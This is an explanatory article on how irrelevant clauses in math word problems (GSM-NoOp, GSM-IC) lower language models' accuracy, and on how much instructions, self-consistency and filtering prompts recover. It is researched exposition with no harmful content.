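# Can prompting fix language models' failures on problems with distracting information?

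## What is a distracting problem, and how do models fail on it?

A distracting problem is a question that includes information with no effect on its answer. Researchers use such problems to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the best-known one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, though five of Sunday's kiwis are a little smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

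Sunday's harvest is 2 × 44 = 88 kiwis, including the five small ones, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, October 2024) shows the answers of two models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B. Both correctly calculated 88 for Sunday, but then subtracted the five small kiwis to get 83 and gave a total of 44 + 58 + 83 = 185.

The remark about size is a distractor, meaning information added to a problem that does not change the correct answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues call theirs No-Op clauses, because they look relevant but require no operation. Adding them lowered the accuracy of all 25 models in the study, and some models lost more than three quarters of their correct answers. The argument that followed was partly about whether a better prompt would have prevented this, so it matters what a prompt is and what the one that produced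 185 contained.

### What the model reads and what it writes

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It takes the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), adds one token to the text, and repeats. The prompt is all the text that someone gives the model before it answers. The context is everything available to the model when it answers, including instructions, examples, documents and earlier conversation. In a test made of school problems, the prompt and the context are the same, but in a long working session the context can run to hundreds of pages.

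A prompt can include solved problems for the model to imitate. Each is called a worked example, or "shot", so an 8-shot prompt has eight. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that the form of these examples can matter a great deal. In one illustration, the model had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the worked example gave only a question and its final answer, the model answered 27. When the same example included the reasoning, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

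Wei and colleagues called these written steps a chain of thought. They wrote eight worked examples with such steps by hand. On a standard set of school problems, these examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models compared with ordinary examples. The improvement came from changing only the prompt, without retraining the models, which is a fair reason to suspect that changing the prompt might fix other failures too.

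### From GSM8K to GSM-NoOp

The standard set was GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It holds about 8,500 problems written by people. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. She has 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

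Solving Beth's problem takes every numeral in it, and so do the other two sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print, one about a farmer's milk and one about the sodas at a party. A model that learned arithmetic from problems like these would get little practice at ignoring a number.

GSM8K was hard for the models of 2021. By 2024 GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, answered 95.2 percent of the test questions correctly. But the test is public, so models may have scored well because the questions or close copies of them were in the training data. The Apple group built GSM-Symbolic to get around this problem, turning each of 100 GSM8K test questions into a template with blanks for names and numbers.

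In one original problem, Sophie's nephew has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube held 62 − 48 = 14 balls. The version of *GSM-Symbolic* that appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, includes the template for this problem (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025). Sophie can have any name, the nephew can become a cousin or a brother, and each of the three toy counts can be between 5 and 100, as long as the toys and the balls add up to the stated total. A new version might have 40 blocks, 25 animals, 35 rings and a total of 200, which changes the answer to 100 but leaves the steps of the solution the same.

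Each template supplied 50 versions, for a total of 5,000 problems. The group treated these as 50 separate tests of 100 questions. They reviewed ten samples from every template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

GSM-NoOp was the same kind of set with No-Op clauses added to the templates. Apple released GSM-Symbolic but not GSM-NoOp, and outsiders have seen only the three problems printed in the paper, so they can't replicate the test exactly. Anyone who wanted to repeat it has had to write new clauses, as Qu and Gomes (2026) did for *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving*.

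The prompt for the main runs began with an instruction to solve the questions step by step, as an expert would. It then gave eight GSM8K problems with written-out solutions, followed by the test problem. The prompt included no warning that a problem might contain information to ignore.

For most models, the group used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so its answer does not depend on chance. The exceptions were o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI's first models trained specifically to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not let outside users control how these two chose their tokens, and their answers to the same prompt varied.

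### How far accuracy fell

For six of the 25 models, the table gives the percentage of problems each answered correctly. Drops are in percentage points.

| Model | Full GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Drop from GSM-Symbolic | Drop from full GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 94.9 | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 | 17.5 |
| o1-mini | 95.1 | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 | 32.1 |
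| GPT-4o-mini | 94.2 | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 40.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 76.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 | 57.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 65.7 |

GSM-Symbolic is the better baseline for measuring the effect of the distractors because GSM-NoOp was built from the same templates. Between GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9 to 63.1 percent, o1-mini's from 94.5 to 66.0, and that of o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, from 92.7 to 77.4. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 80.7 to 18.0. The random choice of names and numbers cannot explain drops this large. GPT-4o's score on GSM-NoOp varied by about 4.5 points from one set of 100 questions to another, and its drop was about seven times that.

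The problems' extra length does not explain the failures either, at least for the stronger models. The group also wrote harder versions of GSM-Symbolic with two added clauses that did change the answer. In one, the price of a hotel phone call falls a second time after 25 minutes, and a 25 percent discount applies if the bill exceeds $10. GPT-4o solved 88.0 percent of these harder problems and o1-preview solved 94.0 percent, so one irrelevant clause hurt these models more than two clauses that required extra steps. Some weak models did worse on the harder set than on GSM-NoOp. Mistral-7B, for example, solved 5.5 percent of the harder set and 16.2 percent of GSM-NoOp.

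News coverage mostly gave a different pair of numbers. Futurism's *Fake It Till You Make It* reported that accuracy had dropped by between 17.5 and 65.7 percent, depending on the model. These figures are percentage points, and they measure the drop from the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions, not from GSM-Symbolic. Phi-3-mini, which fell 65.7 points, lost 78 percent of its original accuracy. The range also comes from a chart of 21 models that leaves out the smallest Gemma model, which fell only 7.4 points but started at just 12.1 percent accuracy.

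A drop in score from GSM8K combines the effects of two changes, the new names and numbers and the added clause. It is uncertain whether the new names and numbers did much harm. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-ran 20 of the models on the original 100 questions and their variants, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. It did not study irrelevant clauses. For GPT-4o, the choice of baseline hardly matters, since its drops from the two baselines differ by 0.3 points.

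The difference between points and percent matters more, because it affects Mirzadeh and colleagues' claim that more recent models declined further than older ones. The older Gemma-7B-it fell by 20.6 points and the newer Gemma-2-9B-it by 63.0. But the older model started at 29.3 percent and the newer one at 85.3, so they lost 70 and 74 percent of their correct answers, respectively. Most of the gap in points between these two models comes from the newer one's higher starting score.

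A useful way to measure a fix is to divide the accuracy it gains by the accuracy lost to the distractor, which gives the share of the loss recovered. GPT-4o's accuracy fell 31.8 points between GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp, to 63.1%. A new prompt that raised it to 79.0% would recover half of that loss.

The models also did not fail every time. GPT-4o solved more than six in ten problems in the set. 9to5Mac quoted a Los Angeles Times column in which Michael Hiltzik wrote that more than 20 models "consistently got it wrong" on the kiwi problem, but the paper prints only two models' answers to it. The question is why errors rose so much on problems of a kind that the better models otherwise almost always solved.

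### What the wrong answers have in common

o1-preview got the other two printed problems wrong. In the first, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper for $19. The question is how much he should pay now, and the problem includes the detail that prices were 10 percent lower last year because of inflation. The listed prices are this year's, so the bill is $162 + $110 + $19 = $291. o1-preview took 10 percent off every price and answered $261.90, which is roughly what Liam would have paid a year earlier.

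In the second problem, a café sells sourdough loaves for $9 and muffins for $3. Someone buys ten of each and plans to give away three loaves and two muffins. The problem asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins. The loaves cost $90 and the muffins $30, so the difference is $60, and the planned donation is irrelevant. Both o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items first, compared seven loaves at $63 with eight muffins at $24, and answered $39. One of the two responses had already calculated the $90 and $30 totals before deducting the donations.

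The arithmetic is correct in all three cases (88 − 5 is 83, and 63 − 24 is 39). The mistake is performing an operation that the question did not call for. Mirzadeh and colleagues also checked the equations that Gemma-2-9B-it wrote while solving GSM-Symbolic and found 98.3 percent of them correct. This shows that the model could calculate reliably on ordinary problems, but they did not report the same figure for GSM-NoOp, so the printed responses are the only evidence here that the arithmetic is also correct on problems with distracting information.

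Their explanation is that the models turn statements into operations by matching patterns. When a problem mentions a discount, for instance, models commonly multiply, regardless of the context. The training data probably contained many problems in which a remark about some of the fruit did require subtraction, such as a remark that five pieces were rotten. The kiwi problem resembles those, so the model subtracts. A solver who understood counting would see that the size of the kiwis doesn't affect how many there are.

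Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that models can match fairly abstract reasoning steps as well as strings of words, but they deny that this is formal reasoning. They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a goal that is new to the reasoner. On this view, a No-Op clause is a good test because it makes a familiar problem slightly unfamiliar. They consider the weakness deep, partly because changing the worked examples in the prompt did not restore the scores of models such as Llama-3-8B.

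The printed errors fit this explanation well. But the group inferred the cause from what the models wrote, did not trace any error to the training data, and often hedged its claims ("potentially", "likely"). Later work disputes both this explanation and its relevance to current models. Qu and Gomes trace one model's errors to a single stage in an otherwise orderly computation. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports no measurable drop in performance, even for GPT-4o, after an audit removed distractors that a reasonable reader might think relevant.

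## What did the two sides claim?

Mehrdad Farajtabar, who led the Apple team, presented its findings in a thread on X in October 2024. According to the AI news site The Decoder, he argued that more data, larger models and more computing power would produce better pattern matchers, but "not necessarily better reasoners." The Los Angeles Times' *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can't think* quoted another of his posts, in which he acknowledged that answering from memorized examples is a weak type of reasoning by some definitions, but not genuine reasoning by others.

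An OpenAI researcher disagreed and thought that a little prompt engineering (rewording a prompt until the model answers better) would probably recover the right answers. Farajtabar replied that this may work for simple cases, but that complex distractions may need exponentially more context. TechCrunch described the exchange on October 11, 2024, in *Researchers question AI's "reasoning" ability as models stumble on math problems with trivial changes*.

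Both statements are cautious, and they overlap. If a short warning led a model to count all 190 kiwis, that would fit either position, because Farajtabar had made an exception for simple cases. The two sides disagree about whether the same fix would work on harder distractions, and about what a success would show about the model. Both assumed that the models' answers were mistakes, an assumption *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* later questioned.

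### The case for a better prompt

The OpenAI researcher's position, with its unstated steps filled in, is roughly this:

1. Under one prompt, a model gets a problem with a distractor wrong.
2. After a small change to the prompt, the same model gets it right.
3. The change did not retrain the model, and a general warning contains no part of the solution.
4. So the model had the ability all along, and the failure lay in how someone asked the question.

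*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) makes a more careful version of this argument. A model that fails at a task in one setting may still have the skill, because it will often succeed once someone rewords the request. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" lets models solve whole categories of problems that they otherwise get wrong. One right answer after several rewordings could be luck, but the paper also claims that with a suitable prompt, a model often does well consistently across different instances of a task.

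For GSM-NoOp, the second step was still a prediction in October 2024. The main prompt didn't tell the model that some information may be irrelevant, so the main results could not show whether such an instruction would help. But the prompt already included chain-of-thought examples, the best-known success of prompt engineering, and the models still failed, so any further improvement had to come from something other than those examples.

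*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* also concludes that if a failure disappears when someone rewords the request, then the techniques that developers such as OpenAI use to get models to follow instructions do not work reliably. Someone who doesn't know to reword the kiwi question still gets the wrong answer, 185.

### The case against it

Mirzadeh and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. Their paper mentions earlier research that dealt with irrelevant information through prompting techniques, and argues that the new results point to a more fundamental problem, since models still struggled after seeing several solved versions of the same question. Combined with Farajtabar's reply, the argument runs:

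1. Understanding a word problem includes telling which of its statements bear on the question.
2. A prompt can correct one simple deviation without giving the model this skill. A warning might stop it from subtracting small kiwis, for instance, and still leave it applying last year's prices to this year's erasers.
3. Complex distractions differ from one another in many ways, so guidance that deals with one may not help with the next.
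4. The context needed to deal with them all may therefore grow exponentially, and prompting would become impractical.

The weakest point is the assumption that guidance about one distraction doesn't help with others. If a single general warning makes a model check the relevance of every statement, the warning can stay the same length however varied the distractions are. This is roughly what the OpenAI researcher expected. Even if each new distraction needed its own sentence, the prompt would grow only in proportion to the number of distractions, so the claim of exponential growth needs a further reason.

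Mirzadeh and colleagues also state their claim in a stronger and a weaker form. In the discussion of related work, they write that the problem "cannot be resolved" by few-shot prompting (adding worked examples) or by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on selected examples). In the conclusion, they write only that these methods cannot *easily* mitigate it, which leaves room for a fix that works but takes effort. Neither version rules out fixing the problem with instructions, because a model may follow a rule stated outright even if it fails to infer the same rule from examples.

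### Three readings of "more context"

TechCrunch paraphrased Farajtabar's reply, and "more context" could mean several things. If it means more worked examples, a simple distractor might take eight solved problems to overcome and a complex one several hundred. Researchers can test this by counting how many examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that the number of examples made no significant difference to performance in preliminary experiments. This is weak evidence, but it suggests a different concern from Farajtabar's, because if accuracy does not rise with the number of examples, even an exponential increase would not be enough.

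Another reading is that "context" means a longer explanation. The prompt would describe various kinds of misleading remark and explain how to treat each, rather than give a one-sentence warning. The amount of context needed would depend on how general the entries can be. With specific entries, the three published GSM-NoOp problems would need one each for the size of objects, past prices and future plans. A general entry such as "check whether a statement changes the quantity asked for" covers all three.

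The third reading is more training data, which is not part of the prompt. The Decoder reported Farajtabar as saying that "exponentially more data" would probably be necessary to handle the variation in models' results as problems become harder. He was talking about difficulty in general, which the GSM-Symbolic experiments increased by adding clauses that *did* change the answer. Unlike the claim in TechCrunch, this one is about harder problems, not more complex distractions, and it most likely refers to training data, not to what a user writes in a prompt.

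Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, though the two are easy to confuse because both contain the word "exponentially" and come from the same researcher in the same month. The costs also fall on different people, since a developer pays for training data once, while a user pays for a longer prompt with every question. Prompt length is also limited by how much text a model can process at a time.

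### Five tests of a cheap patch

"A little prompt engineering" is too vague to test. Almost any failure disappears if the prompt reveals enough of the solution, and a fix that works on one problem may make results worse on others. Here, a fix counts as a simple patch if it passes the following five tests.

*A person can write the prompt without knowing what the distractor is.* "Some of the information may be irrelevant" passes this test, but "Ignore the size of the kiwis" fails. The Decoder's *Irrelevant input causes LLM failures* advises users to reduce their input to task-relevant information before they ask. This may well be good advice, but it fails the test because the user has to do the sorting that the model got wrong. A filtering prompt can pass because it has the model find or remove the irrelevant information.

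*Prompting recovers most of the loss.* Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 ordinary problems, but only 60 after someone adds a distractor to each. If a new prompt raises that to 81, it recovers 70 percent of the loss (21 of 30).

The figure can mislead if the new prompt helps with all problems, including those without distractors. If it also raised the score on the ordinary problems from 90 to 96, the model would still be losing 15 correct answers to distractors under the new prompt, not 9. Running both prompts on both sets of problems would check for this. The figure also means little when the loss is small. If the model lost only two correct answers to distractors, regaining one would count as a 50 percent recovery, though it could easily be chance.

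*It holds for every variant of a problem.* Suppose that 100 base problems each appear with four different distractors, making 400 questions, and that the model answers 360 correctly, for an average accuracy of 90 percent. If the 40 errors fall on 40 different base problems, the model solved only 60 of the 100 under every distractor, so its consistent accuracy is 60 percent, and most of its errors depend on which distractor was added. If the errors are all four versions of the same ten problems, its consistent accuracy is 90 percent, and the model may be unable to solve those ten even without a distractor.

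*It does no harm where the extra information matters.* If five of Oliver's kiwis had been rotten and he had thrown them away, 185 would be the right answer. The harder GSM-Symbolic problems can test this. In the hotel phone problem, a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes, $0.50 until minute 25 and $0.30 after that, with a 25 percent discount on bills over $10. A 60-minute call comes to $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24, and the discount reduces it to $18. If the prompt made a model ignore too many added clauses, the model might skip the discount and answer $24.

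*It takes little compute or human time.* Adding one sentence to a prompt takes almost no extra compute. Self-consistency, which samples several answers and picks the most common one, takes about 20 times as much compute as a single answer if it uses 20 samples. Adapting the prompt to each kind of problem also takes a person's time.

Neither researcher spelled out predictions for these tests, but the two arguments imply different results.

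| Test | If the ability was there all along | If prompting only covers simple deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Written without knowing the distractor | A general warning is enough | Complex distractions need guidance of their own |
| Recovers most of the loss | Yes, for simple and complex distractors | Yes for simple distractors, but less and less as they become complex |
| Holds for every variant | Consistent accuracy recovers along with average accuracy | Average accuracy improves, but some variants of many problems still fail |
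| Does no harm | The model still uses clauses that matter | The model also starts to ignore clauses that matter |
| Costs little | The same few sentences work throughout | The prompt has to grow steeply with complexity |

The OpenAI researcher's statement implies only that a little effort would recover much of the lost performance. The other predictions in that column follow from the stronger conclusion that the model could already tell relevant information from irrelevant. A fix could raise scores as the researcher predicted without supporting that conclusion, for example by making the model ignore every unusual remark.

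### Does a good prompt reveal an ability or supply it?

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction influential in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies it to language models. The paper defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely behavior matches that standard. A student can perform well on a test without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite knowing the material because of panic.

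Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers apply the distinction to models in only one direction, readily doubting that a model's success shows competence but too often treating a failure as proof that competence is missing. In one of their examples, an earlier comparison had found that people handled the grammar of sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses better than models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. A modest change to the prompt had reversed the conclusion, which is what the OpenAI researcher expected to happen with the Apple results.

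The parallel is imperfect because the GSM-NoOp prompt included eight examples. It also matters what the test is meant to measure, since Millière and Rathkopf excuse a failure only if its cause is independent of the capacity under test. Trouble with an unfamiliar answer format, for example, is not evidence that a model lacks a grasp of grammar. The remark about small kiwis is independent of arithmetic, and the model that calculated 88 − 5 = 83 did its arithmetic correctly. But if the test is of understanding word problems, the failure can't be excused, because deciding what to do with the remark is part of the task. Much of the dispute depends on which ability is being tested. The Apple team wanted to know whether models understand mathematical concepts, so the failures count by its own standard.

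The OpenAI researcher's side has another possible reply. Millière and Rathkopf describe cases in which a network has learned a general method but a different process interferes with it. In small networks trained on modular addition (the kind of sum used with clock times, where 9 + 5 gives 2), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a general method could form while memorized answers were still lowering the network's test scores. Similarly, a model might be able to work out that the kiwis' size is irrelevant, while a tendency to subtract whatever follows "but five of them" gets in the way. A warning would then work by weakening that tendency. In that case, the model would have the ability the OpenAI researcher claimed, even though the pattern matching the Apple team described was causing its errors. This is a conjecture for GSM-NoOp, because the evidence for interference comes from much smaller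 networks doing a much simpler task.

The opposite suspicion is that the person writing the prompt does part of the model's work. *Social Evolution of Published Text and The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports an argument that prompt engineering is a sophisticated form of the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, until a psychologist found that it was responding to its questioners' unconscious movements. On this view, a prompter who keeps rewording a question until the model gets it right is steering the model toward an answer they already know.

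This is a strong objection to prompts adjusted to a particular problem, but a weaker one to a general warning written in advance, because the model still has to find the irrelevant statement itself. However, every problem in GSM-NoOp contains a distractor, so a warning that there may be irrelevant information is a correct hint every time. A fairer test would mix these problems with others in which the added clause matters, and use the same warning for all of them. The warning would then be useless by itself, and a model could do well on both kinds of problem only by judging each clause. For this reason, the test for harm is the one of the five that bears most directly on whether the model has the ability.

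Someone could still object that a competent solver shouldn't need a warning. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) supports this with a definition under which the properties of language that competent speakers rely on to do a task should determine their performance, and other properties should not affect it. By analogy, a competent solver's answer to the kiwi problem should not depend on whether the problem mentions size or whether the prompt contains a warning. A model that passed all five tests would still fall short of this standard whenever someone left the warning out. But the definition is for knowledge of word meanings, and according to the paper, there is no generally accepted framework for studying competence in language models.

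People may not meet such a strict standard either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that humans would also fail, and against too readily seeing human-like tendencies in their output. The Apple team's comparison with schoolchildren was an assumption, since the GSM-NoOp experiments tested only models.

One way to reduce the prompter's influence is to look at the probabilities inside the model. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to text, and its performance in what it does when prompted. For example, a model may fail a question about grammar because it cannot use information that its own probabilities contain. For the kiwi problem, a researcher could compare the probabilities of two solutions that are identical up to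 Sunday's 88 kiwis, after which one subtracts five and the other does not. If the correct solution were only slightly less probable than the incorrect one, a small change to the prompt might be enough to make it more probable. If it were far less probable, the warning would have to shift the probabilities much more.

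## How much do instructions and filtering prompts recover?

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already published a test of the simplest prompting fix when the OpenAI researcher predicted that a little prompt engineering would recover the right answers. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, they added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information. This recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the distractors. Longer prompts that make the model find the distractor before solving the problem have done better, but they require extra calls to the model.

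### One sentence against 4,000 distracting problems

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from 100 GSM8K problems. In one, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. Claire is 18 now, so Jessica is 24. Just before the question, the distracting version adds that 20 years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica.

The group generated these sentences from templates that varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected to a person in the problem, and whether its number was within a factor of ten of the problem's own numbers. This produced 58,052 problem variants, called GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context). To limit costs, the group tested a random 4,000, or about 40 per base problem.

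The base problems were easy because the group kept only those that at least one of its prompting methods could solve. The main model was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family. With a basic prompt containing one short worked example with a chain of thought, it solved 95.0 percent of the base problems but only 72.4 percent of the distracting variants, a loss of 22.6 points.

Adding the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, to 77.8 percent. That recovered 24 percent of the 22.6 points lost to distracting information. The table compares this instruction with the other fixes tried on the same model.

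| Prompt for code-davinci-002 | Average accuracy with distractors | Share of the loss recovered | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 72.4 | – | 6 |
| With the instruction | 77.8 | 24% | 15 |
| With a distractor in the worked example | 76.8 | 19% | 14 |
| With both | 78.1 | 25% | 17 |
| Self-consistency, 20 samples | 88.1 | 69% | 30 |

The instruction did no better with other ways of prompting. It recovered 19 percent of the loss with least-to-most prompting, in which the model first breaks a problem into smaller questions, and 8 percent when the model wrote its solutions as short computer programs. With text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, it recovered 25 percent with a chain of thought and 9 percent with least-to-most prompting. The instruction never recovered much more than a quarter of the loss.

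Self-consistency passes that test, but its gains are partly general, since it also raised code-davinci-002's accuracy on the base problems, from 95.0 to 96.0 percent with a chain of thought and from 94.0 to 99.0 percent with least-to-most prompting. With least-to-most prompting, it reduced the accuracy lost to distractors from 16.5 points to 5.6, about a third of the original loss. Accuracy on the distracting variants rose from 77.5 to 93.4 percent, which would count as a 96 percent recovery only if measured against the original base accuracy. Self-consistency also fails the test of cost because it generates 20 solutions per question.

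### Why average accuracy flatters these fixes

At least one of the 20 sampled solutions was correct for 99.7 percent of the problems. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that the model had the ability all along, because a model with a one-in-four chance of success on each attempt would also get at least one of 20 attempts right 99.7 percent of the time. A user who doesn't know the answer also can't tell which of the 20 to trust.

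The results are much worse when measured by consistent accuracy. With the basic prompt, code-davinci-002 solved 6 of the 100 base problems under every distractor tried. Adding the instruction raised this to 15. The best result in the study was 45, from least-to-most prompting with self-consistency.

Requiring every variant to be right is a harsh measure when each problem has about 40. A solver that got each variant right with a probability of 98 percent, independently of the others, would get all 40 right only 45 percent of the time. The best method got 6.6 percent of the 4,000 variants wrong, or about 264. These errors fell on 55 base problems, an average of about five errors in 40 variants for each. So the model could usually solve these problems, and whether it failed depended largely on the added sentence.

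Distracting sentences lowered accuracy most when they resembled the problem. With the basic prompt, accuracy was 80.7 percent when the distractor was off topic and 63.1 percent when it was on topic. Accuracy was also lower when the distractor mentioned a relative or neighbor of someone in the problem (68.3 percent) than when it used an unrelated name (76.6 percent). The size of the distractor's number mattered less, with accuracy at 70.2 percent when it was similar to the problem's numbers and 74.6 percent when it was very different.

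Some errors also differ from those in the kiwi problem. In one problem, Maria's $8 bar of soap lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. An irrelevant sentence adds that her neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. The model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. It didn't use the 10, so the extra sentence seems to have disrupted its reasoning without becoming a step in the calculation.

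The instruction did little harm to ordinary problems. On a separate set of GSM8K problems, accuracy fell from 60.3 to 58.8 percent with a chain of thought and rose from 59.8 to 60.3 percent with least-to-most prompting, which Shi and colleagues count as no drop. Most statements in GSM8K problems matter, so a model that had started ignoring too much would have done worse. But these statements also look relevant. The experiment did not isolate the harder case of an unusual clause that changes the answer, such as the discount on the hotel phone bill.

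Longer prompts did not always work better. Shi and colleagues replaced the single worked example with four examples that needed more reasoning steps. This raised accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60.3 to 66.3 percent, but on distracting problems with more than two steps, accuracy fell slightly, from 70.8 to 69.4 percent. Adding the instruction raised accuracy on these distracting problems to 76.0 percent with the single example but only to 70.6 percent with the four, so most of the instruction's benefit disappeared. Shi and colleagues suspect that the model fitted its answers too closely to the examples, none of which contained a distractor.

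The group also tried the instruction on questions about newspaper-style accounts of football games, where most of the text is naturally irrelevant to any one question. Accuracy improved by 1.0 to 2.6 points, depending on the model and prompt.

### Making the model sort the information first

The instruction requires the model to identify irrelevant information while solving the problem. A filtering prompt makes this a separate task. Three methods do this, and they differ in what happens to a statement the model classifies as irrelevant.

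Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, have the model rewrite the problem. They blame distraction on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of a text when it predicts the next token, because it gives some weight to irrelevant parts too. The method's name comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thinking. It has two steps:

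1. A prompt asks the model to extract the part of the text that is related and useful, and to restate the question separately.
2. The model receives only this rewritten version and answers it. The original text is gone.

In one example, Megan has five pieces of candy, and Mary has three times as many and then gets ten more. The distractor is that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat used the 1,000 in an equation and concluded that Mary had 328 pieces of candy. When it rewrote the problem before solving it, it left out Max and got the correct answer, 25.

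On GSM-IC problems with on-topic distractors, the method raised the model's accuracy from 51.7 to 61.3 percent. With randomly chosen distractors, it raised accuracy by about 12 points. An instruction to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve accuracy.

Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, leave the problem intact and add notes about which statements matter. Their method, I3C, works as follows:

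1. A program splits the problem into statements with at most one quantity each, followed by the question.
2. A small language model turns each statement into a list of 1,024 numbers, such that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If a statement's similarity to the question, or its average similarity to the other statements, is below 0.5 (identical lists would score 1), it becomes a suspect.
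3. For each suspect, a prompt asks the main model whether the statement is relevant to solving the problem.
4. The model's verdicts go into the prompt, along with an instruction to ignore the irrelevant conditions, and the model solves the original problem.

The third step is necessary because similarity is only a rough guide to relevance. In one problem, Steve is 5 feet 6 inches tall and grows 6 inches, Mary is 5 feet tall, and the question is how tall Steve is in inches. The program flags both Mary's height and Steve's growth as possibly irrelevant. The answer, 66 + 6 = 72, depends on the growth, so the main model has to recognize that the growth is relevant.

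Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models*, use analysis-to-filtration prompting, which combines analysis with deletion. The model first breaks the problem into clauses, explains whether each one is irrelevant, and names the irrelevant information. A second prompt has the model rewrite the problem without that information, and the model then solves the shorter version. Solved examples of the analysis, which the model helped generate, guide the first stage.

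Jiang and colleagues tested this on their own distractors because they found that GSM-IC's hardly affected the GPT-3.5 models. They created a new set, GSMIR, by inserting a sentence into each of 500 GSM8K problems that had a closer logical link to the story than GSM-IC's distractors did. For example, if Enrique sold six shirts, the distractor might be that he insists selling an average of seven a day is the best way to maximize profit.

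The table compares the three filtering methods with a plain prompt and with the instruction. Wu and colleagues divided their GSM-IC problems by length.

| Problems and model | Plain prompt | Instruction | Filtering prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-IC on-topic, Llama-2-70B-chat (Weston and Sukhbaatar) | 51.7 | No consistent gain | 61.3 |
| GSM-IC two-step, GPT-3.5-Turbo (Wu and colleagues) | 87.0 | 89.2 | 92.7 |
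| GSM-IC longer, GPT-3.5-Turbo (Wu and colleagues) | 82.0 | 84.4 | 88.6 |
| GSMIR, GPT-3.5-Turbo (Jiang and colleagues) | 50.2 | 48.4 | 74.9 |

The GSMIR result is the most impressive. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 79.3 percent of the same problems without distractors, so the filter recovered 24.7 of the 29.1 points lost, or 85 percent. It recovered about 80 percent with two other ways of prompting the same model. The share varied more for GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, a version that accepts longer prompts, ranging from 42 to 82 percent. That range excludes prompts without any written reasoning, with which the model failed most problems even when they had no distractor.

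I3C's gains are harder to interpret. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, it improved accuracy by 5.7 and 6.6 points on the two sets of GSM-IC problems, but by an average of 6.9 points across eight sets, most of which were not designed to distract. The gain was 7.5 points on SingleEq, whose problems Wu and colleagues describe as having no irrelevant conditions. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having the model examine the problem more carefully, rather than from recovering accuracy lost to distractors.

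### When the filter removes something useful

A filter can mistakenly delete useful statements. Wu and colleagues compared their notes with a variant that used the same verdicts to delete statements instead. On two-step problems, accuracy was 92.7 percent with notes and 89.2 percent with deletion. On longer problems, it was 88.6 percent with notes and 84.8 percent with deletion. They attribute the difference to some of the deleted statements being useful, since a model that can still see the full problem can use them despite a wrong verdict.

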